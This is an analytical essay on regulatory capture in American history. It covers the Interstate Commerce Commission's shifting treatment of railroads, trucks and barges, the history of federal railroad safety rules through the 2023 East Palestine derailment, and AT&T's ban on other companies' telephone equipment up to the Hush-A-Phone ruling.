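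Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, also argues that earlier generations knew private interests could corrupt public institutions, and that progressive reformers designed regulation partly to limit corporate influence. This is a good reply to histories that treat regulation as the industry's project from the start. It doesn't settle how the commission behaved decades later, because later officials could have failed to prevent industry control even if the agency's founders understood the danger.

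### Weak, then strict

Congress had acted cautiously, unsure whether it had the power to regulate in this way, as Gordon notes in *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The railroads went to court to limit the law. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set future rates. In another case that year, the Court let railroads cite competition to justify charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one. These rulings left the commission even weaker than it was when Olney called its supervision nominal.

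*The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, is the most influential account of what followed. It attributes the commission's early weakness to the combined opposition of the railroads and the courts. Here, as in California in 1896, the railroads defeated their regulator in court but did not control it.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the commission the power to set maximum rates. Farmers and shippers had pressed for it, and President Theodore Roosevelt vigorously supported it. In 1911 the commission rejected the railroads' first request for a general rate increase and set demanding criteria for future requests. Over the next few years it refused further increases or granted only a small part of what the railroads requested. Wholesale prices rose sharply in 1916, but the railroads got no substantial relief until March 1918. The commission also attacked the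 New Haven railroad's pursuit of a transport monopoly in 1914, and gave the Justice Department its hearing record for an antitrust suit.

Another historian, Albro Martin, thought the commission had been far too strict. According to McCraw, Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission's decisions after 1906 starved the railroads of capital and so began their long decline. McCraw objects that competition from trucks, cars, electric railways and airlines contributed much more to the decline. They disagree about how much damage the commission did, but neither view suggests it was working for the railroads. In the commission's history, the capture theory fails most clearly in the years from 1906 to 1917.

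### The turn toward the railroads

Huntington explains the change by arguing that an agency needs more political support than opposition to keep its powers and budget, and must find new supporters when old ones lose interest or influence. By 1920 the commission had ended the worst discrimination between customers, so shippers had less reason to fight for it. Farmers were losing influence as cities grew, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little enthusiasm for strict regulation. Railroad managers, meanwhile, had decided to accept the commission.

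The Transportation Act of 1920 also changed the commission's job by requiring it to set rates so that the railroads as a whole would earn a "fair return" on the value of their property. It also gave the commission new powers over minimum rates, pools, new lines and the issue of securities. The commission needed the companies' cooperation to do all this.

Huntington measures the results by comparing freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913.

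| Period | Freight rates | Wholesale prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1924–1929 | about 165 | about 140 |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 |

In the period Huntington studied, the commission last refused a general rate increase outright in 1926. Wholesale prices fell more than 30% between 1929 and 1932, but freight rates rose slightly because the commission granted "emergency" increases. It approved ten more general increases between June 1946 and September 1951. From 1940 onward, it also granted the railroads exactly what they requested in every important passenger fare case. Huntington interprets the gap between rates and prices as what the commission gave the railroads in return for their support.

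That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison starts from 1913, when the commission was refusing rate increases the railroads said they needed. If rates were too low then, part of the later gap may have been a correction. Wholesale prices are also a poor measure of what it cost to run a railroad, especially in a depression, when a company had to spread its fixed costs over less traffic. Congress had also ordered the commission to protect the industry's earnings, and an agency that follows such an order has not been captured in Posner's narrow sense. McCraw criticises a study of Wisconsin's railroad commission for never showing that rates there were too high, and the same objection applies to Huntington's index.

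Other historians agree that the commission lost its vigour in the 1920s but disagree about why. Bernstein believed it had come to identify with the railroads. Another explanation is that the Republican presidents appointed more conservative commissioners. *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy* (Revell, 2000) tests these ideas on disputes over whether one railroad had to let another use its terminals and tracks. At first the cases seem to show a steady retreat. In 1922 the commission ordered a railroad to share its facilities, and in 1926 it essentially reversed that ruling. It later unanimously refused to make the Pennsylvania Railroad open its Hell Gate Bridge in New York to competitors.

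Revell finds exceptions to the pattern. In a 1922 case from York, Pennsylvania, an appointee of Democratic President Wilson gave the strongest defence of a railroad's freedom to run its business. In July 1928, a month after the Hell Gate decision, the commission made a railroad continue to share twelve miles of its main line. Revell concludes that the commission's own procedures and precedents significantly protected it from outside pressure. He also cites the economist I. L. Sharfman, who found that presidents and members of Congress had tried to sway decisions but that private interests never had. Much of the political pressure was on behalf of regions. For example, the Senate refused to reappoint one commissioner because of his votes on coal rates.

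Capture is unproven for the 1920s. The commission became more generous to the railroads, but partly because of a new statute, and nobody has shown what fair rates would have been.

### Trucks and barges

The 1930s provide better evidence, because by then the railroads wanted the commission to restrain their competitors. Trucks were taking the railroads' most profitable freight, and no federal agency controlled what truckers charged. The commission admitted in its 1932 annual report that there was "substantially no demand" for regulating truck charges to protect shippers. The demand for regulation came "chiefly from the railroads", which wanted minimum prices to keep truckers from undercutting them, not the maximum prices that protect customers from a monopoly.

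The commission nevertheless endorsed truck regulation that same year and kept supporting it until Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. Representatives of the railroads helped draft the legislation. All the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers opposed it. Some long-haul trucking firms favoured regulation from the start, but most truckers did not. Their national association came to support it late, after the commission promised to put trucks under a separate bureau, independent of the staff who regulated railroads. The commission later took away most of that bureau's independence.

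Once it had control over trucks, the commission often gave the railroads more freedom to compete:

- From 1937 to 1940 it made truckers justify their price cuts but did not require the same of railroads. It continued this practice even after Congress changed the law in 1938 to put both under the same burden of proof.
- It let railroads offer special low prices for very large shipments and denied truckers the same right.
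- In 1940 railroads in the South cut their charges on some 3,500 kinds of goods. The commission let the cuts take effect without suspending them for investigation, despite fierce opposition from truckers.
- It interpreted the rights of existing truckers narrowly, so that many firms lost permission to operate routes they were already running.

The commission also applied different cost rules to railroads and truckers. Suppose carrying a load adds $60 to a carrier's costs, and the load's share of fixed costs such as buildings and equipment is another $40. A trucker generally had to base its price on the full $100, whereas a railroad could offer anything above $60. There is an economic case for giving railroads this freedom, since much of their spending is fixed and any load priced above its added cost helps to cover it. But that doesn't justify denying truckers the same freedom.

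Barge and ship operators had similar complaints. Between 1930 and 1934 the railroads filed 136 applications to charge less for a longer haul than for a shorter one, to undercut water carriers. By April 1935 the commission had approved 88 and rejected 19, with the rest still pending. Farmers, shippers and most water carriers fought to keep the commission out of water transport, but the Transportation Act of 1940 extended its authority over them too. The commission then took until July 1948 to decide a dispute over barge rates that had begun in the mid-1930s, and the delay helped the railroads. Coastal shipping shrank from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 in 1949, though the war had suspended the service and Huntington does not blame the commission alone.

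Some evidence counts against capture by the railroads. The commission's bureau for trucks worked closely with the trucking industry, which praised it while the railroads criticised it. Truckers themselves had requested some of the minimum rates that later hampered them. Even so, in Huntington's cases the commission repeatedly fell short, to the railroads' advantage, of the "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation" that the Act of 1940 called for. That requirement gives the test a definite standard of the public interest.

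### The Reed-Bulwinkle Act

The commission also helped railroads avoid competing with one another. Railroads set many of their prices through rate bureaus, committees in which rival companies agreed on what to charge. The commission considered these bureaus useful, but the Supreme Court had held that the antitrust laws applied to railroads and prohibited competitors from fixing prices. The Justice Department brought eleven major antitrust cases against carriers between 1935 and 1948. Only one of them, against a trucking bureau, began with information from the commission.

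The clearest example is a 1932 agreement among the major western railroads, which set up an elaborate system for settling rate disputes. Commissioners knew about the agreement but never examined it in detail or required the railroads to file it. The Justice Department did not learn of it until 1943. It asked the railroads for a copy on 9 April and received one on 14 April, the same day the railroads filed the agreement with the commission. They cancelled it nine days later.

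The commission then lobbied Congress alongside the railroads to legalise the bureaus, so the railroads did not need to persuade an unwilling regulator. Senator Burton Wheeler introduced a bill at the commission's request in 1943, and its representatives testified for a later version. In 1948 Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto, allowing the commission to exempt rate agreements from the antitrust laws. Huntington found that the commission used this power leniently.

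### What the railroads gave in return

The railroads rewarded the commission with public praise and political protection. A committee of the Association of American Railroads called it "eminently qualified", and a railroad lawyer wrote a book to show how well the commission had done its job. *Railway Age* praised the "collaboration" between regulator and industry. Huntington names only one regular critic among railroad spokesmen, Robert R. Young, who was generally at odds with the rest of the industry.

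More important, the railroads fought to keep the commission independent of the president and tried to enlarge its powers. They helped defeat a 1937 proposal to place it inside an executive department. They tried and failed to have it take over airline regulation, and by 1950 their association was urging Congress to give the commission every federal activity concerned with transport.

In 1950 President Truman proposed to give administrative control of the Interstate Commerce Commission to a chairman he would choose. He submitted similar plans for five other commissions. A Senate committee considered objections to four of the plans. After hearings dominated by railroad witnesses and their allies, it supported only the objection to the Interstate Commerce Commission plan. The full Senate rejected that plan 66 to 13.

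Huntington writes that railroad support saved the Interstate Commerce Commission from a change imposed on the five other commissions. His own footnote shows that this is an exaggeration, because on the same day the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, by 50 votes to 23, with 49 needed to reject it. Still, eleven senators opposed the plan for the Interstate Commerce Commission but accepted the nearly identical one for the Federal Communications Commission.

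This is much better evidence of intent than the Olney letter, because it records what the railroads did. They pressed for the truck and barge laws, helped draft the truck law, and campaigned for the antitrust exemption. It is harder to prove that their support caused the commission's individual decisions. Huntington infers an exchange from the timing, but does not show commissioners trading a ruling for help in Congress. The commissioners may simply have regulated railroads for so long that they saw transport as the railroads did, which would be closer to Kwak's cultural capture.

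Despite that doubt, the period from about 1935 to 1950 comes close to passing Carpenter and Moss's test, and the trucking law comes closest. The law was entry-barrier capture and may also have been strong capture. The commission itself had found that shippers did not need protection from high truck charges, so the public might well have been better off without economic regulation of trucks. That is not true of everything the commission did, because many shippers still had no practical alternative to a railroad with monopoly power.

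### How dependence weakened the commission

Huntington chose the word "marasmus", a medical term for gradual wasting away, because he thought the commission's friendship with the railroads was slowly destroying it. The alliance had made sense in the 1920s, when almost all commercial transport went by rail. By 1950 trucks, aircraft and pipelines were growing, and the railroads' political influence was shrinking along with their share of the traffic. The commission could not easily change sides again, because its decisions had antagonized the growing industries. Truckers wanted Congress to break it up, and the airlines had blocked its attempts to regulate them.

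The commission had also fallen out with much of the government. The Justice Department tried to recover several hundred million dollars that it believed the railroads had overcharged the government during the war, and the commission sided with the railroads. The Department of Agriculture and the price-control agencies opposed the commission's rate increases. In 1950 the government created an under secretary for transportation in the Department of Commerce, who began to take over leadership of transport policy.

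Huntington saw further signs of the commission's decline in its court record. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93% of cases from 1936 to 1940, 82% from 1941 to 1945, and 74% from 1946 to 1950. These figures alone don't show that favouritism caused the drop, since the justices and the kinds of cases also changed. But some of the defeats did concern favouritism, as in 1947, when the Court struck down higher rail charges that the commission had approved for grain arriving in Chicago by barge.

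He proposed abolishing the commission as an independent agency and setting up separate regulators for railroads, roads and waterways under the secretary of commerce. He argued that an agency deserves independence only if independence makes it impartial. If the agency already depends on one industry, shielding it from elected officials merely preserves that industry's influence.

Congress did not take this advice, and the commission survived for another 43 years. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 largely deregulated the railroads. *Slow Train Coming?*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, blames a century of severe regulation for bringing the industry close to ruin. That complicates a simple story of capture, but an industry can win protection from its rivals and still suffer from the regulation that provides it. The commission closed on 31 December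 1995. By then, according to American Heritage's *RIP ICC*, the railroad monopoly had been gone for several decades.

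## Did railroads also capture safety regulation?

The Interstate Commerce Commission enforced federal railroad safety law from 1893 until 1967. It inspected couplers, brakes and signals while also protecting the railroads from competition by trucks and barges, and its record on safety was better than its record on competition. Railroads delayed some safety rules and wrote others, but there is little evidence that they controlled the commission's safety work. Their position on a rule often depended on who would bear the losses from an accident. They promoted strict rules on explosives, which could destroy their own property, and resisted many rules that mainly protected their employees.

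### Couplers and brakes

In the 1880s trainmen joined most cars with a link and pin, standing between the cars to guide the parts together by hand. They slowed trains by turning hand brakes on top of moving cars. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993), a history published by the Federal Railroad Administration, reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling caused 44% of the casualties, and makers of artificial limbs advertised to railroad workers.

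Railroads generally opposed safety laws in the 1880s, citing the cost and the effect on operations. But several states had passed conflicting laws, which gave the companies a reason to accept a single national rule. The Master Car Builders' Association, an industry body, began studying a standard coupler. McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done.

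Congress passed the first Safety Appliance Act, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, in March 1893. It required cars to have handholds and standard-height drawbars (the bars that carry the couplers) by 1 July 1895. By 1 January 1898, cars also needed couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars, and trains needed enough power brakes for the engineer to control their speed from the locomotive. Each violation carried a penalty of $100.

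The act gave the American Railway Association, the railroads' trade body, 90 days to choose a standard drawbar height. If it failed, the commission would choose. The association proposed a height, and the commission adopted it in June 1893. Letting the industry choose carried little risk, because railroads constantly exchanged cars, couplers had to meet at the same height to work, and the law provided a fallback.

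The railroads won a larger concession on timing. The act let the commission extend the deadlines after a full hearing and "for good cause". The companies asked for more time, and the act did not take full effect until 1 August 1900. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, they could not afford to withdraw the cars that lacked the equipment because of hard economic times. The delay for couplers and brakes was two years and seven months. McDonald gives July 1895 as the deadline for the whole act, which makes the delay look about twice as long.

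McDonald reproduces the yearly casualties from coupling and uncoupling cars, from which the rates below follow.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Killed per 10,000 | Injured | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 17.3 | 8,753 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 11.3 | 5,539 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 10.1 | 5,055 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 7.8 | 2,377 | 11.4 |
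| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 10.6 | 3,506 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 7.0 | 3,116 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate fell by about 60% and the injury rate by more than three quarters. The act was not the only cause. More than half of the fall in the death rate had happened by 1894, long before the deadline, when a depression had reduced the railroads' business and they employed fewer trainmen. The injury rate is better evidence that the equipment worked, because it fell slowly from 1894 to 1899, then dropped 60% in two years as the extended deadline arrived.

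The same figures give a rough estimate of the harm the delay caused. At the 1901 rates, coupling would have injured about 6,400 fewer trainmen in 1898 and 1899 and killed about 90 fewer. Both estimates are probably too high, because some railroads would have missed the original deadline anyway. Still, the commission's leniency led to more trainmen being injured and killed. Whether this was capture depends on whether the railroads' financial difficulties were a good enough cause for extending the deadline. Congress had expressly allowed extensions, and the commission did eventually enforce the law.

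Changes in reporting also affect the figures. The railroads supplied the accident data themselves, at first in their annual reports, until Congress required them in March 1901 to report accidents to the commission. Recorded coupling deaths then rose from 141 in 1902 to 269 in 1904. The *Railway Age Gazette*, a trade journal, suggested that better reporting had hidden some of the improvement since 1893.

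A stricter reporting law took effect in July 1910. The railroads disliked it but preferred one federal system to many state ones, and helped develop its provisions. Between 1910 and 1913, recorded injuries to railroad employees rose 79% while deaths rose only 10%, so the railroads had probably left many minor injuries out of their earlier reports. The commission had depended on the companies for its facts, the simpler kind of information capture, and the law reduced that dependence.

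### The unions as a counterweight

The railroad unions grew partly out of funds for injured workers and the families of those killed, and they strongly supported the act of 1893. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, says its early organisation was the leading advocate of safer railroad work. That is the union's own account, but McDonald also says the unions consistently supported stronger rules and enforcement.

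Stigler's argument about concentrated gains and scattered losses does not fit railroad safety well. A trainman with a one-in-nine chance of injury each year had a great deal at stake and already belonged to a group that could lobby Congress.

The act also let workers put pressure on railroads without going through the commission. In injury cases, employers could argue that a worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job had accepted the risk. The act abolished that defence where the equipment was illegal. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could not escape liability under the act by showing that it had taken reasonable care of its equipment. The commission could postpone a deadline, but once the deadline had passed, the commission could not stop an injured brakeman from suing.

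The commission became stricter after 1900. In 1903 Congress required power brakes on at least half the cars in a train and let the commission raise the share. The commission raised it to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. In its annual reports for 1904 and 1905, it blamed long working hours for accidents. The railroads replied that limits would be expensive and would disrupt service at harvest time, but in 1907 Congress limited train crews to 16 hours at a stretch.

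The companies also fought a 1915 law that extended federal inspection from boilers to the rest of the locomotive. Boiler accidents fell from 892 in 1915 to 83 in 1935, and deaths from 86 to 12. McDonald adds that the railroads also benefited, because better-maintained locomotives spent less time out of service.

A regulator can evidently favour an industry on prices without favouring it on safety. In the early 1920s, when Huntington thought the commission was turning toward the railroads, it was still making them install expensive safety equipment. In June 1922 it ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train control, which can slow or stop a train when its driver fails to obey a signal. In January 1924 it gave much the same order to another 47.

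About 27 of every 10,000 railroad employees died in accidents in 1903, compared with 10 in 1923 and 5 in 1931, according to *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, part of a 1978 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The study attributes much of the decline to the early safety laws. It also observes that Congress often required every railroad to use a device that had already been proven. This made the laws easier to enforce, since an inspector could see whether a car had the right coupler. The railroads' own safety programmes probably helped too, though the companies had started them partly to head off more regulation.

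McDonald describes the commission's approach as cooperative from the start and says federal railroad inspectors are normally former railroad employees. Both could be signs of cultural capture, although the inspectors came from labour as well as management, and an inspector needs to know how a railroad works. McDonald was writing for the agency that employed those inspectors, so his praise for cooperation is weaker evidence than the casualty figures or the orders the commission issued against the industry's wishes.

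### The Bureau of Explosives

The railroads themselves demanded regulation of explosives, because a box of dynamite badly packed by its manufacturer could destroy a train. Aldrich (2002), in *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances*, traces some of the first American rules to the Pennsylvania Railroad. The company had trouble enforcing them, and shippers who disliked its precautions could try a less careful railroad. The Pennsylvania therefore pressed the American Railway Association for rules that would apply to every line.

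In May 1905 a train struck dynamite near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and newspapers reported 20 deaths and 100 injuries. The association drew up common rules that year, and in 1907 it set up the Bureau of Explosives to inspect shipments and improve packing, though the Office of Technology Assessment dates the bureau to 1905. Its chief inspector, B. W. Dunn, had been an army ordnance officer.

The railroads also wanted federal law to back their rules. James McCrea of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a House committee in 1904 about his work preparing a bill, and in 1908 he lobbied senators for a new one. The commission took no public position. Congress passed the new bill that year, authorising the commission to regulate how companies packed, marked, loaded and handled explosives in transit.

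The commission then relied heavily on the bureau. The commission's 1911 regulations followed the bureau's standards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Hazardous Materials Transportation Regulations* (1986). In 1921 Congress formally allowed the commission to use the bureau's services, an arrangement that Aldrich notes already existed. The commission delegated extensive rulemaking and enforcement work to the bureau. In 1960 Congress extended this permission to other industry associations, and a committee of the railroads' association gained authority to approve tank car designs.

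The industry deliberately obtained the law and supplied its contents, so this history meets the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but it does not meet the second, which requires a shift away from the public interest. Aldrich calls the arrangement a public–private partnership, in which the commission provided legal authority while the bureau inspected shipments, encouraged better packing and developed the rules. Hardly anyone else was pressing for such rules. In 1907 explosives shipments accounted for only 132 of more than 120,000 deaths and injuries from railroad operation, and Aldrich found little interest among the popular press or labour groups.

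The partnership worked because the railroads had good reason to prevent explosions, which could wreck their trains and leave them with large claims for damages, while shippers bore much of the cost of better packing. The bureau was mostly checking other companies' packages, so its conflict of interest was milder than the one at Boeing, where employees checked parts of their own company's aircraft on behalf of the aviation regulator. The bureau could still have been too hard on shippers, and in 1913 explosives manufacturers formed their own institute, partly to deal with the bureau together.

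The commission, meanwhile, never developed much expertise of its own. *Hazardous Materials Transportation Regulations* attributes the commission's reliance on outside bodies to its small staff and their limited technical knowledge. The commission did not publish figures on explosions or the resulting casualties, so the available statistics were unofficial. McDonald credits the rules with a reduction of more than 78% over 15 years, but he doesn't specify whether he means accidents, casualties or damage. The commission was poorly placed to judge how well the bureau did its work.

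The rules also became harder to follow. Shipping a new dangerous material or using a new container required specific permission, so the regulations grew case by case into a mass of detailed specifications. Other agencies copied them for ships and aircraft. Congress transferred the work to the new Department of Transportation in 1966. In 1970 it told the department to build up its own technical staff, but then did not approve the extra positions.

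In 1973 a cargo jet carrying several tons of hazardous materials crashed. Investigators found a general lack of compliance with the rules. They blamed divided authority, complex regulations, companies' unfamiliarity with those regulations and too little government surveillance. In January 1975 a new law gave the secretary of transportation broad authority over dangerous cargo on every kind of transport. The Department of Transportation began withdrawing the bureau's powers in August 1978.

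The department said in the Federal Register's *Hazardous Materials Regulations; Withdrawal of Certain Bureau of Explosives Delegations of Authority* (1980) that it wanted to bring existing arrangements into line with the purposes of the 1975 law. It was deciding who should hold public authority, and its decision did not depend on proof that the bureau had abused that authority. The department promised to keep relying on the bureau's expertise and recommendations.

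Under the new procedure, the bureau still tested products but no longer approved them. For a new explosive, for example, the bureau would examine the product, and the applicant would send the results to a government official, who decided whether to approve it. If the official refused, the applicant could appeal within the department.

The department withdrew most of the remaining powers of the Bureau of Explosives, an industry body, in May 1980 and nearly all the rest in April 1981. The second rule, *Withdrawal of Bureau of Explosives Delegations of Authority and Miscellaneous Amendments* (1981), also allowed the government's Bureau of Mines to test explosives, so the department no longer depended on a single laboratory. But the same rule gave legal force to the gas industry's standards for pressure-relief devices on cylinders and stopped requiring official approval of each device. One commenter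 objected that this would bring in a second rulemaking body. The department answered that removing a prior approval was a form of deregulation.

### The brake law of 1958

Congress gave the railroads' own rules legal force in the *Power or Train Brakes Safety Appliance Act of 1958*. The act required the commission to adopt the Association of American Railroads' rules for installing, inspecting, maintaining and repairing power brakes. The association had first adopted them in 1925 and revised them several times. The commission could change the rules only after a hearing, and "solely for the purpose of achieving safety".

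The law strengthened regulation in one respect, because a railroad that broke the association's rules now faced federal penalties. The commission also had some influence on the rules. In 1924 it had reported that better brakes were possible and essential, and then asked for tests, which the railroads' association helped to arrange. McDonald writes that these tests led to a new type of air brake, which the association required on cars that railroads exchanged.

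The rules were hard to change later. *Safety Laws and Regulations*, another chapter of the 1978 study, points out that the law seemed to prevent the government from clarifying a rule or removing an obsolete one unless the change affected safety. The commission thought it could approve any change that did not make trains less safe, but union representatives thought each change had to make them safer.

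The disagreement reached the courts in 1971, when the United Transportation Union challenged a change whose main purpose was to make brake inspections cheaper. The union believed the change would reduce safety. The court upheld it because a government hearing examiner had found that it would increase safety, and ruled that the original motive did not matter. The study concluded that the 1958 law had at least discouraged rulemaking and tended to preserve the status quo.

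The law made it harder for railroads to weaken their own rules once Congress had adopted them, and harder for the government to improve those rules as technology changed. It is a poor example of capture, but it does show the risk of writing an industry's current practice into law. A deadline for reviewing the rules would have kept the benefit of the industry's experience without locking in its 1950s practices.

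### Derailments and the act of 1970

Despite the railroads' earlier efforts to keep the commission independent, Congress moved its safety work into the Department of Transportation in 1966, and the Federal Railroad Administration took over in April 1967. The commission kept its economic functions, so the officials responsible for railroad safety no longer worked for the agency responsible for railroad earnings.

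Congress also gave a new National Transportation Safety Board the job of determining the causes of accidents, and the board became fully independent in 1975. The reason, according to *Safety Laws and Regulations*, is that a safety agency may struggle to judge an accident objectively if the cause reflects badly on its own policies or staff. But the study adds that an investigator concerned only with safety might recommend measures that cost far more than they are worth.

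The new administration inherited a gap in the law. Federal inspectors could enforce the specific laws on couplers, brakes, locomotives and signals. If they found some other hazard, McDonald writes, they could point it out to the railroad but could not make it act. They therefore could not impose general standards for track. The gap was serious because derailments had increased sharply in the 1960s, as railroads with falling profits put off maintenance, and trains were carrying more hazardous materials in large tank cars.

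The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 gave the government authority over all areas of railroad safety and required it to issue initial rules within a year. The act grew out of discussions among railroads, unions, states and the Department of Transportation. Safety regulation before 1970 was weak mainly because of gaps in the statutes, so replacing the inspectors would not have fixed it. Railroads had opposed many of the earlier laws, but that alone does not show that they caused the gaps.

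Broader powers did not bring quick results. McDonald calls 1973 the worst year for railroad safety since 1957, and critics attacked the amount and quality of enforcement, especially for track. Congress responded by giving states and railroad employees ways to act when the Federal Railroad Administration did not. From 1978, a state could seek penalties itself if the agency had not acted within 90 days of learning about a violation. A 1980 law prohibited railroads from punishing employees who reported hazards and let an employee in imminent danger sue the agency to force it to issue an emergency order.

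Railroads also took advantage of uncertainty over which agency was in charge. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces generally, tried to inspect railroad workplaces. The companies argued that they were exempt because the Federal Railroad Administration regulated their safety, even though that agency had no rules on the hazards in question. Every appeals court that considered the argument rejected it. But *Safety Laws and Regulations* reports that railroads had contested almost 40% of the inspections over four years, and that the government had collected only 11% of the fines.

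The Federal Railroad Administration dropped its own proposed workplace rules in March 1978. According to the same study, both agencies and the railroads were to blame for the resulting gap, and nobody knew how much harm it had done. This episode is one of the clearer signs that the industry weakened safety enforcement, but the railroads did so by openly fighting a regulator in court.

A preference for cooperation also caused delay. In 1974 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended a federal rule against using alcohol or drugs before or during work. Later in the decade, the Federal Railroad Administration worked with unions and management on voluntary measures instead of issuing a rule. A 1979 report that it sponsored classed 23% of operating employees as problem drinkers. After a series of accidents in the early 1980s, the agency wrote a rule, which took effect in February 1986,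 twelve years after the recommendation. Because the agency was cooperating with the unions as well as the companies, capture by the railroads does not fully explain the delay.

### Union Pacific and East Palestine

In November 2004 *The New York Times* reported that the acting head of the Federal Railroad Administration had vacationed with Union Pacific's chief Washington lobbyist. Such a friendship could lead to cultural capture, but the report does not show that it affected a particular agency decision. Showing that would require evidence that the agency treated Union Pacific more leniently than other railroads with similar violations.

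On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Eleven of the 38 derailed cars carried hazardous materials. Three days later, responders who feared an explosion released and burned the vinyl chloride in five tank cars. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2024 that the burn was unnecessary. It found that Norfolk Southern had not passed on dissenting expert opinions to the official in charge, who depended on the company for information.

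Trackside detectors had measured the bearing at 38, then 103, then 253 degrees Fahrenheit above the air temperature. Norfolk Southern's own rules required crews to stop a train immediately at 200 degrees, and the last two detectors were about 20 miles apart. No federal rule specified the spacing of detectors or the bearing temperature at which a train had to stop.

The brake rule that the government repealed in 2018 would not have covered this train, although some critics blamed the repeal for the derailment. The rule, which railroads had opposed, required electronically controlled brakes on certain trains carrying flammable liquids. The lack of any rule on detectors is more relevant, but it doesn't by itself prove that the industry blocked one.

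In March 2023 senators from both parties introduced a Railway Safety Act that would have set federal detector standards, required two-person crews and raised fines. A Senate committee approved it in May, but it expired without a full Senate vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Federal Railroad Administration issued its own rule on crew size in April 2024. The largest railroads had meanwhile agreed, through their association, to place detectors closer together and to stop trains at 170 degrees above the air temperature. The lower limit would probably not have stopped the East Palestine train any sooner, since the second reading was only 103 degrees above, but closer detectors might have caught the bearing earlier. Because the agreement was voluntary, federal inspectors could not penalise a railroad for ignoring it.

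## How did AT&amp;T use network safety to keep rivals out?

For decades AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, banned customers from attaching other companies' equipment to their lines. It argued that such equipment could damage the network and injure its workers. Some of the danger was real, but the ban also covered harmless devices, and regulators allowed it until 1968. The market opened fully only after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced AT&T's control over equipment with a published technical test.

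### Vail's bargain

Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents began to expire in 1893, and within about ten years AT&T had more than 3,000 competitors. Its market share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, and its return on investment fell from 46% to 8% (Pai, 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). Theodore Vail returned as AT&T's president in 1907 and planned to buy up rivals and accept public regulation. He considered competition and regulation "inconsistent with each other" (Broadband Breakfast, *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*).

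AT&T bought independent telephone companies and a controlling stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit, and the postmaster general pressed for federal ownership of the telephone system. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, settled the suit with a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, stop buying independent companies and connect the remaining ones to its long-distance lines.

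Pai calls the settlement "regulatory-capture in action". AT&T and the independents swapped territories until they rarely competed for the same customers. An independent that connected to AT&T's long-distance lines had to use them wherever it could, which made it hard for anyone to build a rival network. But AT&T made its promises to a prosecutor, under threat of a breakup, and the independents helped negotiate them, according to the historian Richard John, in *One Great Medium?*. Pai was also arguing against new telecommunications regulation. The settlement was bad for competition, but it is weak evidence that AT&T controlled a regulator.

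In 1921 Congress gave AT&T firmer protection with the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge if state authorities and the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions, according to the website History of Computer Communications. In approving nearly all of them, the commission was following the policy behind the law, because Congress had come to see consolidation as natural and desirable.

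The Communications Act of 1934 made the new FCC responsible for telephones. AT&T kept its monopoly and accepted regulation of its rates. Telephone companies had to file tariffs, documents that set out their charges and conditions of service. The FCC could suspend a tariff or strike it down, but if it did nothing, the company's terms took effect. AT&T could therefore ban other firms' equipment in its tariffs, and a rival had to persuade the FCC to remove the ban.

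### Hush-A-Phone

*Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Oakes, 1983), a federal appeals court opinion, distinguishes two AT&T monopolies. Regulators accepted the company's monopoly over long-distance service, and over local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. AT&T also monopolised telephone sets and office switchboards, without the same official sanction, by cutting off customers who attached another company's equipment. State regulators, and later the FCC, approved this ban, which they then considered necessary for safe operation because telephones send electrical signals into the network.

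The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. It sent no signals. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. When AT&T told sellers and users that its tariff prohibited the device, the maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in 1950, heard final arguments in November 1951, and then took more than four years to dismiss the complaint.

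The FCC found that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone companies' facilities, and it rejected as "largely conjectural" their claim that the clumsy attachment would leave more telephones off the hook. But when a user pressed the cup to the face for full privacy, the other party heard a quieter and somewhat distorted voice, which the FCC treated as damage to the telephone system. It also gave the device no credit for keeping out background noise, because AT&T sold switches that did the same.

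A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, Bazelon (1956) pointed out that callers could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T allowed. The muffling affected only the two people on the call, and the FCC had found no injury to anyone else. The court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

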